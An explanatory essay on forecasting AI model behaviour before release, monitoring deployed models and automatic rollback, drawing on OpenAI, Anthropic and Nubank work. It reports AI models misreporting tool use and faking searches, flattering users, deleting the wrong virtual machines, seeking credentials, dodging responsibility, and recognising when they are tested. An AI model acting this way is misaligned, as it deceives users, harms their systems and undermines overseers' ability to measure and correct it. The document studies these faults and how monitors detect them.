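Competition means that each week of delay hurts the developer more. 24 Канал's *OpenAI выпустила модели GPT-6 Sol и Luna* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 90 minutes before OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. If OpenAI had waited another week, customers would have had that week to try Claude Opus 5.5 first. The timing is good evidence that the companies compete closely, but it doesn't show that either of them cut its testing short. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra within days of the September launch, so competitive pressure evidently doesn't decide every case.

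Some users would prefer not to have the update. OpenAI plans to remove GPT‑5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, under a general policy of retiring models that are two generations old. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes people who considered it the last great writing model or said they would cancel their subscriptions. One called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research, a complaint that may be about deliberate safeguards in the newer models rather than a fault.

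Online complaints can't show how many users dislike the new model, because satisfied users have little reason to post. But the complaints can still point to real losses that don't show up in the developer's averages.

Letting such people keep the old model would reduce the harm from a bad update, but OpenAI says that retiring old models frees computing power, which lets more people use the newer ones. Every old model kept in service also needs monitoring and security fixes. As a compromise, OpenAI keeps one previous generation, so GPT‑6 remains available alongside GPT‑6.2. Dissatisfied users can switch back to the older model, and the company can return to it if the new one fails.

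## Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

Keeping an old model available helps people only after they have run into a fault in the new one. A developer could instead try to predict an update's faults, and how common they will be, before anyone uses it. Ordinary offline evaluations are poorly suited to this, because developers often choose the prompts for their difficulty.

### Replaying old conversations

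In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which uses a candidate model to replay past user conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method in five steps.

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation through that message and discards the rest. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. The developer adds any new faults to its list, finalizes the instructions for grading each one, and has another model count how often they occur. If 30 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations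 and compares the results with the forecast.

The last step lets the developer find out whether the forecast was wrong. A score on a set of difficult prompts cannot be checked against what happens after release, because it does not predict how the model will behave in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the Thinking versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, which gave three launches to predict. The graders looked for 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

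The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its safety reports. The other method assumed that every fault would be as common as in the previous model.

### How well the forecasts did

When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI had challenging prompts for only nine of the faults, all involving disallowed content. Over the three launches, the rates of those nine faults changed that much 13 times. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts.

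This gap makes the challenging prompts look slightly worse than they were. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where both the old and the new model passed every test, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

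A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it also needs to know how often a predicted change happens. In the same 27 cases, the simulation predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Ten of the 12 rates moved in the predicted direction, and seven changed by at least that factor. The simulation did worst on GPT‑5.2, for which it predicted a fall in all nine kinds of disallowed content. Three of them rose, including sexual content, which became two-thirds more common.

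The predicted fault rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Across all three launches, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible guess would produce a high correlation, because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT‑5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT‑5.2's rates, and the typical error was about the same for both.

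Williams and colleagues had registered a formal version of this comparison in advance, which scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases that later occurred. Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It did better on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. The eight out of 11 is weak evidence for the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed.

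The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT‑5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT‑5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
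| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows why a developer might want such forecasts. GPT‑5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT‑5.2, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The last row shows the danger of relying on them. The simulation predicted that the update would almost eliminate "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though the model had run a search. The update instead made it three times as common.

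Williams and colleagues also made some of their GPT‑5.4 forecasts after release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the launch, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. They later found they had entered GPT‑5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. After they also corrected an error in the figures for the challenging prompts, the simulation still predicted rates better than those prompts did (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

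### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT‑5.4's own conversations with GPT‑5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the results had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this replay with the original one, which had used GPT‑5.2's conversations. The two errors multiply:

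actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / replay of old conversations).

The errors can also cancel. If the environment makes a fault look twice as common as it is and the older conversations make it look half as common, the forecast will be right by accident.

For GPT‑5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a problem OpenAI has since fixed. This is fairly good news, because engineers can correct software more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

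The study measured GPT‑5.4's real behaviour only between one and three weeks after its launch. People may take longer than that to discover what a new model can do and change how they use it. Even without a new model, rates varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between models. Edits to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation. The researchers now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

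### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the candidate model writes only the last reply, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones, so a replay can't show behaviour that builds up over several turns. For example, the candidate might encourage someone's delusion a little more at each turn, until the conversation reached a point that the older model would never have reached. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were averages over all kinds of conversation, most of which probably don't develop in this way.

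OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent one message a week, a fault at that rate would still occur 2,500 times a week. A developer could replay more of the conversations where a rare fault is likely and then correct for the skewed sample, but they would need some idea of what the fault is.

The study also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out API traffic, so it provides little evidence about customers who build their own products on a model.

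Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons. That is too unreliable to decide a launch, but it could help an outsider notice when a company's own forecasts look implausible.

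### Whether models recognise the test

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Replaying real conversations should make detection less likely, because the prompts come from ordinary users.

Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT‑5.2 could tell evaluations from real use by giving a second copy of the model complete conversations to classify. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

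A model that can recognise a test may not think about it while answering, so the researchers also examined the model's written reasoning. GPT‑5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how people might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those evaluations, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

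The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* concludes that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. This seems right for GPT‑5.2 in chat, but later results from coding tasks are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, up from 2.8% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

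OpenAI repeated its comparison of the two models after excluding the tasks on which either had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had an advantage over Sol. But this excludes only tasks on which a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what it put in its reasoning.

### Simulating the tools as well

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services outside the conversation. An unreleased agent working on live systems might delete real data. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the response to each action. That model can use the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only connections to other services.

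To test how realistic the simulated endings were, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model the real ending of a task beside a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of the extra information. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. In tests of two later models, GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Astra, the simulated endings were chosen about 42% of the time.

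OpenAI has used these simulations at several launches. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that Sol would take severe unauthorised actions in coding tasks more often than GPT‑5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it wiped three others instead. OpenAI also had to decide how much misbehaviour was acceptable. It released the model because such actions were still rare, and advised people to supervise it.

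OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks for Astra. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for Sol. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, and a developer that looked only at the total would have missed this increase.

OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare its earlier forecasts for GPT‑5.5 fairly with the later measurements, so that launch missed the fifth step. Improving the method is sensible, but if OpenAI changes it at every launch, nobody can tell how reliable the forecasts are. It could avoid this by running the old method alongside the new one for one more release.

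### Simulated customers at Nubank

A company can also simulate the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a large digital bank in Brazil, tests its customer-service chatbots this way. Some of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, so they have an interest in its success.

The simulator generates customers with different problems, personalities and ways of writing. Each one talks to the chatbot for several turns and responds to its replies. When the chatbot tries to look up a delivery or order a new card, the simulator makes up a plausible result.

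Before testing a change, Nubank's engineers write down what they expect it to improve and what result would be good enough. They run the current chatbot and the changed version under the same simulated conditions and have a language model grade both sets of conversations. If the changed version meets the standard, it becomes eligible for an A/B test with real customers. Otherwise, the engineers revise or drop it.

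Alcobaça and colleagues tested whether simulated scores could be trusted by comparing them with real ones for four chatbot versions that Nubank had already used. They took 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each version. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two, and the correlation between the simulated and real scores was 0.74. This is weak evidence because, with only four versions, a random ordering would have at most one neighbouring pair swapped one time in six. However, a simpler simulator did much worse, ranking the best version last.

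The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19. A chatbot might handle a detailed explanation well and still fail when a customer types "card??" and leaves. Experts who read a mixture of conversations correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

Nubank then used the simulator to develop a new chatbot that could handle more kinds of card requests. In simulation, the first version unnecessarily transferred customers to staff in 22.4% of conversations. Three revisions raised this rate, and a fourth reduced it to 16.0%. Testing in simulation may therefore have spared real customers three bad versions. But Nubank did not test those versions live, so it can't tell whether any of them would have performed well with real customers.

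The new chatbot replaced the old one after an A/B test in which its recommendation score was 36.69 points higher. This score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would strongly recommend the service minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. The self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person, rose by 4.9 percentage points. These large gains show that the new chatbot was better, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from simulation. A fairer test of the method would compare teams developing the same chatbot with and without a simulator.

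In a second project, the engineers tried 29 combinations of models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose an open-weight model, Qwen3.5‑122B‑A10B, although it failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. They improved its instructions before any customers saw it. In the A/B test, the self-service rate then rose by 8.82 percentage points. The recommendation score did not change significantly, but the result was compatible with a fall of up to four points.

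Few companies could run 29 live tests to find one good candidate, so screening candidates before live testing may be the best use of simulation, even when its scores are inaccurate. The simulator only has to discard most of the bad candidates, because live tests can correct its errors about the ones that remain.

A simulation with invented tool results doesn't test the bank's own systems. The chatbot may order a replacement card and receive a message that the order succeeded, but that doesn't show whether the real system would send the card, send two, or take so long to respond that the customer gave up. Nubank's simulator doesn't measure such delays or side effects, or check whether changes remain in the bank's records after the conversation. A simulation of this kind would also have missed Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, because the fault was in the servers.

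### Whether a forecast would have caught GPT‑4o's flattery

OpenAI's simulation would probably have detected the sycophancy in GPT‑4o's April 2025 update if someone had told the graders to look for it. The fault was common and appeared in single replies, so finding it did not require long conversations. If flattering replies had risen from 5% to 10%, replaying fewer than 500 conversations per version would usually have shown the increase. Replays also include vulnerable users in proportion to their numbers.

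But none of the 20 faults in the study was sycophancy, even though the study came more than a year after the problem with GPT‑4o. The closest was encouraging emotional reliance, where the forecast was a third of the actual rate. For reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs, the forecast was 3.1 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 5.2. In both categories the forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, while the actual rate was well above it. The forecasts were therefore poor for the faults most like GPT‑4o's. The single-reply design may explain this, since emotional reliance often develops over many turns. OpenAI's tests with adversarial simulated users do cover longer conversations about emotional reliance, but they don't give a rate for ordinary use.

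A grader for sycophancy would need checking too. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called flattering answers objective, and a grader model trained on human preferences might make the same mistake. The developer could first test the grader on answers that experts had labelled.

The automated auditor is meant to find faults that nobody has named, but there is much less evidence that it can. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT‑5.1, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They showed that their auditor would have found it before release, but they did so when they already knew it existed. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT‑5.1, which made it easier to find than most.

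For GPT‑5.4, the auditor found no new faults in about 700,000 real conversations. From this, the researchers conclude that no new fault occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. The calculation assumes that the auditor detects every new fault that appears at least ten times. One success with a common fault does not justify that assumption. A developer could test it by training several unusual habits into a model and seeing how many the auditor finds.

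The auditor might also have read GPT‑4o's flattery without reporting it. The auditor looks for misaligned behaviour, and the graders for dishonesty rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, where a model may acknowledge that a claim is false. GPT‑4o answered without writing out its reasoning, so the auditor would have seen only that the new replies were warmer and more encouraging. OpenAI might well have counted that as an improvement, since people in the A/B test liked the replies.

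The testers' complaint, as the Times reported it, was specific enough to turn into instructions for a grader. Replaying past conversations requires no new users or waiting period, so OpenAI could probably have compared the old and new versions on the same few thousand conversations within a day or two.

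## Monitoring after release and automatic rollback

Once an update is live, the developer can measure its behaviour instead of predicting it, so monitoring might replace some human review. Reviewers can notice a fault that nobody has identified before, judge how serious it is, trace it to a particular change and, if the company lets them, stop the release. Software can stop a release faster than any person, and with a proper comparison group it can often trace a fault to an update. It is less dependable at noticing new faults, and people still have to decide how much each fault matters.

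Developers have little official guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, from checking whether the system still works to tracking its effects on society. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and had no clear plan for what to do when a monitor detected something odd. The publication describes these problems and leaves the solutions to later work.

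### Stored prompts and classifiers

The simplest monitor sends the same prompts to the live service at regular intervals and compares the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends including some prompts whose usual answers are characteristic of the model, to reveal changes in its personality.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for such tests. Let g_t(x) be the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, declining, or passing the request to a person. The drift between two versions is

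D = P[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)].

Suppose that, out of 1,000 stored prompts, a new version declines 30 that the old one answered and answers 20 that the old one declined. The total number of refusals rises by only 10, but 50 responses have changed, so D is 5%. Someone can read those 50 responses in an hour or two. D doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, and it doesn't reflect changes in what an answer says. GPT‑4o's flattering update still answered people's questions, so D might have been close to zero for that update.

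A developer can catch changes in content by storing many answers to each prompt and comparing the whole range with a later version's answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests two possible baselines, the previous version and the original one. Using both would also reveal small changes that add up.

Businesses that build on someone else's model can run the same kind of test. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes that they write down how the model is allowed to behave, group their tests by type of risk, and refuse any new version that fails. In an exploratory trial on several model versions, tests of specific risk areas found declines that overall scores did not show.

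A customer that doesn't test a model for changes may learn of one from other customers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers using GPT‑4 in March 2023 noticed that it was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Forum posts revealed the change after about a week, and no monitoring alert went off. Because such a change causes no errors, the paper recommends tracking the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones.

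Stored prompts cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Classifiers can check a random sample of real conversations for known faults, but a low number of flags could mean either that the model is behaving well or that the classifier is broken. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. A developer can guard against this by sending known bad conversations through the classifier every day and raising an alarm if it misses them.

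Ordinary operating metrics can also reveal behavioural faults. The bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning also stopped the program from reusing stored copies of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. An alert on how often resumed sessions failed to find a stored copy might have exposed the bug without anyone judging the quality of the code.

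### How far to trust a model grader

To detect faults such as flattery, a developer usually needs a model grader, a language model that scores replies according to written instructions. It can score thousands of replies an hour, but the developer has to know how well its scores match those of human experts.

Simple agreement with experts is a poor measure of how well a grader detects flattery. If experts consider 5% of replies flattering, a grader that never flags anything agrees with them 95% of the time. The developer needs to know what share of flattering replies the grader catches and what share of other replies it wrongly flags.

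Suppose a grader catches 80% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 2% of the others. When 5% of replies are flattering, the grader flags 5.9% of all replies. If an update doubles flattery to 10%, the grader flags 9.8%, so the increase is easy to see. But the new version may flatter people in a subtler way. If the grader catches only 40% of the new version's flattering replies, it flags 5.8% of all replies, and the developer sees no increase.

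A grader could easily miss flattering replies if the developer trained it and the model on similar data, because it might then rate highly the same replies that the model has learned to write. To measure how many it misses, experts could label about 500 random replies from each new version. If 10% were flattering, the sample would contain about 50 examples, enough to distinguish a grader that catches 80% from one that catches 40%. At a minute per reply, the labeling would take one person about a day.

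Graders can also be too harsh. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, even if the problem is trivial. It may call ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy", or describe a correct answer as overconfident because it contains no hedging. Letting the grader answer "nothing notable" reduces this error.

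A steady bias in either direction affects both versions if the developer compares them at the same time, so it matters much less than it would if the developer reported the result as the true rate of harm. Anthropic advises against reporting its own tool's results that way.

Claude seems to be a reasonable judge of some other things. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a study in which METR asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would take without AI. The estimates correlated with developers' times from an earlier study, though Anthropic doesn't say how strongly. Time estimates are easier to check than judgments of flattery because they can be compared with recorded times. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good reference answers as a major barrier to monitoring, since such answers often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist.

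### Looking for faults nobody has named

To find a new fault, a monitor has to organise conversations without a list of what to look for. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that shows analysts groups of similar conversations without showing them the conversations themselves. A small language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, giving similar descriptions similar numbers, and uses these to sort them into groups. It discards groups with too few conversations or users. A larger model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information.

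Clio identified the correct category for 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected problems during launches, and that it uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

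A developer could compare an old version with a new one by clustering their conversations into groups. The groups differ from run to run, so the developer should cluster conversations from both versions together and look for groups where one version is over-represented. If both versions had equal traffic, a group of 400 conversations should contain about 200 from each, give or take about 10. If 260 came from the new version, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, even among thousands of groups.

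Grouping conversations by topic would not have revealed GPT‑4o's flattery, because people were asking about the same things as before. The developer would have to group them by how the model behaved, and there is much weaker evidence that this works. The 94% figure covers only topics. Anthropic says the original study did not validate judgements of the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that researchers shouldn't cite its accuracy figures to support such judgements. Even for topics, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group. A fault that affects 1% of conversations could be hard to distinguish from these errors.

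Clustering is also slow, despite its low cost. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks, because a badly worded question puts conversations into misleading groups. In February 2026, Anthropic began partnerships with three outside research groups, which each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic published the first results in August. That is far too slow for deciding whether to keep an update, although a company could prepare a fixed set of questions and reuse it at every launch.

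Complaints can also reveal unexpected faults. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made its Claude Code repairs possible. Surveys may do little to balance complaints with the views of satisfied users. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

A developer could monitor conversations for frustration, but frustration doesn't always mean that the model has done badly. In studies that Anthropic supported, Stanford researchers found that friction often helped people clarify what they wanted, and Oxford researchers found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and were more positive when it was warm. A monitor that only counted annoyed users could therefore flag a more honest model and pass a flattering one.

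### The audit of Claude Code

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). The complaint attracted more than 2,200 reactions within days. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published the report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), under the name benvanik.

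The audit covered 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls, from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude itself wrote the report. The table shows some of the report's measurements.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
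| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are good signals for a monitor because software can count them from the log of the model's actions, without grading the code or reading what the user wrote. A monitor can also detect changes in them quickly. If an update doubled the share of edits to unread files from 6% to 12%, about 350 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect the increase.

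The audit's explanation is less certain than its counts. From early March, Claude Code no longer displayed the model's reasoning, so the audit estimated the reasoning's length from the length of a signature attached to each block. Where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and 600 by mid-March. The audit concluded that shallower thinking had caused the decline, and noted that complaints rose as Claude Code stopped displaying the reasoning.

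Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the new setting only hid the reasoning on screen and didn't affect how much reasoning the model did. This answers the point about timing well, but it doesn't explain why the estimates had already fallen in February.

Anthropic's later account supports the audit's findings for March, when two of the company's three faulty changes took effect. The interruption rate in the audit nearly doubled again late that month, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, which fits the start of the reasoning bug on March 26.

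The account doesn't cover the February decline. Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic acknowledged. One possible reason is that Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, in Claude Code that month, and the audit did not separate results by model. Another is that the software was allowing the model too little reasoning on some turns. A Hacker News commenter took a later reply from bcherny as an admission of such a bug.

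The user's work had also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and often more than five in March, spread over ten projects, and monthly requests to the model rose from about 1,500 to 119,000. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period of the table and 15,000 in the last. Some of the new projects may have needed less reading.

A script that caught Claude trying to stop work early or deny responsibility for a fault was triggered 173 times in 17 days, and never before 8 March. This is one of the report's most striking figures but also one of its weakest, because the report describes the script as unnecessary in the earlier period. The earlier zero may only mean that nobody was counting such attempts then.

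The audit is good evidence that Claude Code got worse for this user, but weak evidence of the cause. Anthropic could have learned much more from the same measurements if it had randomly assigned users to each change. benvanik suggests counting corrections such as "you're not done" across all users as an early warning, which seems sensible if the developer compares the counts between versions rather than watching the total.

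### An automatic rollback rule

A rollback rule lets software stop an update, which OpenAI's testers did not have the authority to do in April 2025. The example below uses illustrative numbers for a chatbot update that might increase flattery.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | A random 5% of users get the update, and another random 5% stay on the old version as a control |
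| Measurement | Each hour, a grader checks 1,000 replies from each group, one per user |
| Trigger | Strong evidence that flattery is more than 1.2 times as common with the update |
| Minimum sample | 500 users in each group |
| Who gets the alert | The engineer on duty, the team that made the update, and the people who review model behaviour |
| Reversal | All new messages go to the old version within minutes, and only a named manager can restart the release |

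The developer could use the betting test, with bets set to suit a doubling of flattery, and reverse the update if one dollar turns into 100. This limits the chance of a mistaken rollback to 1%. If flattery doubled from 5% to 10%, the test would need about 150 flagged replies on average, which would take about an hour to collect. If flattery quadrupled, fewer than 200 replies from each group would usually be enough, so the developer would only have to wait for the minimum sample, which takes half an hour. A rise from 5% to 6% should not trigger the rule, because the developer has decided in advance to tolerate it.

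A rollback from 5% of users can be this quick because the old version is still serving everyone else. After a full release, the developer may have to load the old model onto thousands of machines, which helps explain why OpenAI needed about a day to reverse the GPT‑4o update. Developers should therefore keep some capacity ready for the old version until the main risks have passed.

Monitoring also has to check that the rollback worked. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found the instruction to write shorter messages in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. This is one person's account, but a few stored prompts would be enough to check such a claim.

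To set the rule, people have to write the grader's instructions and judge how serious a fault is. The limit of 1.2, for example, would be far too lenient for replies that encourage suicide. People make these judgements before the release, when nobody is under pressure to rescue a particular update.

Preset limits can trigger a rollback only for faults that developers have anticipated. If clustering reveals an unfamiliar pattern, the software could stop the update from reaching more users while a reviewer decides whether to reverse it. Pausing does little harm if the reviewer answers within a day, and it avoids automatic rollbacks over unfamiliar but harmless patterns.

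Automatic rollback can also do harm. If an update fixes dangerous medical advice but makes answers slightly more flattering, rolling it back restores the dangerous advice. For such updates, the rule should alert someone who can compare the two faults.

### Harm that rollback can't undo

Returning to the old model doesn't recover money that someone invested on bad advice, or files that an agent deleted. The Stanford researchers found that over half of the Claude conversations they studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People directed the work themselves in nearly three-quarters of conversations, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. But Anthropic adds that they vary in how much of Claude's output they understand.

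If a monitor triggers a rollback only after detecting irreversible harm, some of that harm has already happened. Suppose an update makes a coding agent delete the wrong files in 1 of 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks to be reasonably sure of seeing a single case. With 200,000 tasks a day and 5% of them on the new version, this takes three days and causes three wrongful deletions on average. A full release would cause 60 in the same time. Limiting the update to 5% of tasks prevents most of the damage, while the monitor adds little protection until the damage has begun.

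It is better to watch for attempts to delete files without permission than to wait for a serious loss, because the attempts appear earlier and are more common. If an agent makes such an attempt in 1 of 200 tasks, and 1 in 50 of those attempts destroys something important, about 600 tasks are usually enough to see at least one attempt. The developer can also make the agent ask before deleting anything, or keep deleted files in a recoverable folder for a month.

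A faulty model's output can also remain in the service after a rollback. Many chatbots save notes about their users for later conversations. If a flattering version recorded that someone's business plan was brilliant, the restored version would read the note and might build on it. Old replies also stay in unfinished conversations, where they can influence the next answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that some incidents require quarantining memories, and others require retraining or withdrawing a model. If the developer trains on user feedback, it should also set aside the ratings the faulty version received, or the next update may learn the same habit.

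To do any of this, the developer has to know which users and tasks the faulty version reached. The survey recommends logging the model version, the details of each tool call and any approval the user gave. With these records, the developer could tell users which answers came from the faulty version. A warning may reach someone before they sign a contract or take the next dose of a medicine, though it can't reverse a decision already made.

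### Privacy and delayed harm

The people best placed to judge a fault often can't read the conversations where it occurred. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. If a group of conversations is labeled "uncritical sycophancy", nobody using the tool can open one to check the label. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic had the outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, whose conversations anyone can read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

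Summaries may not protect privacy completely either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations they targeted, and almost none of their confident answers were wrong. Anthropic replies that such an attack would be very hard in practice, since outsiders don't know when it will sample conversations or what it will ask. It also hired a team at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit didn't consider an attacker who knew the design of a study, such as one of the outside researchers.

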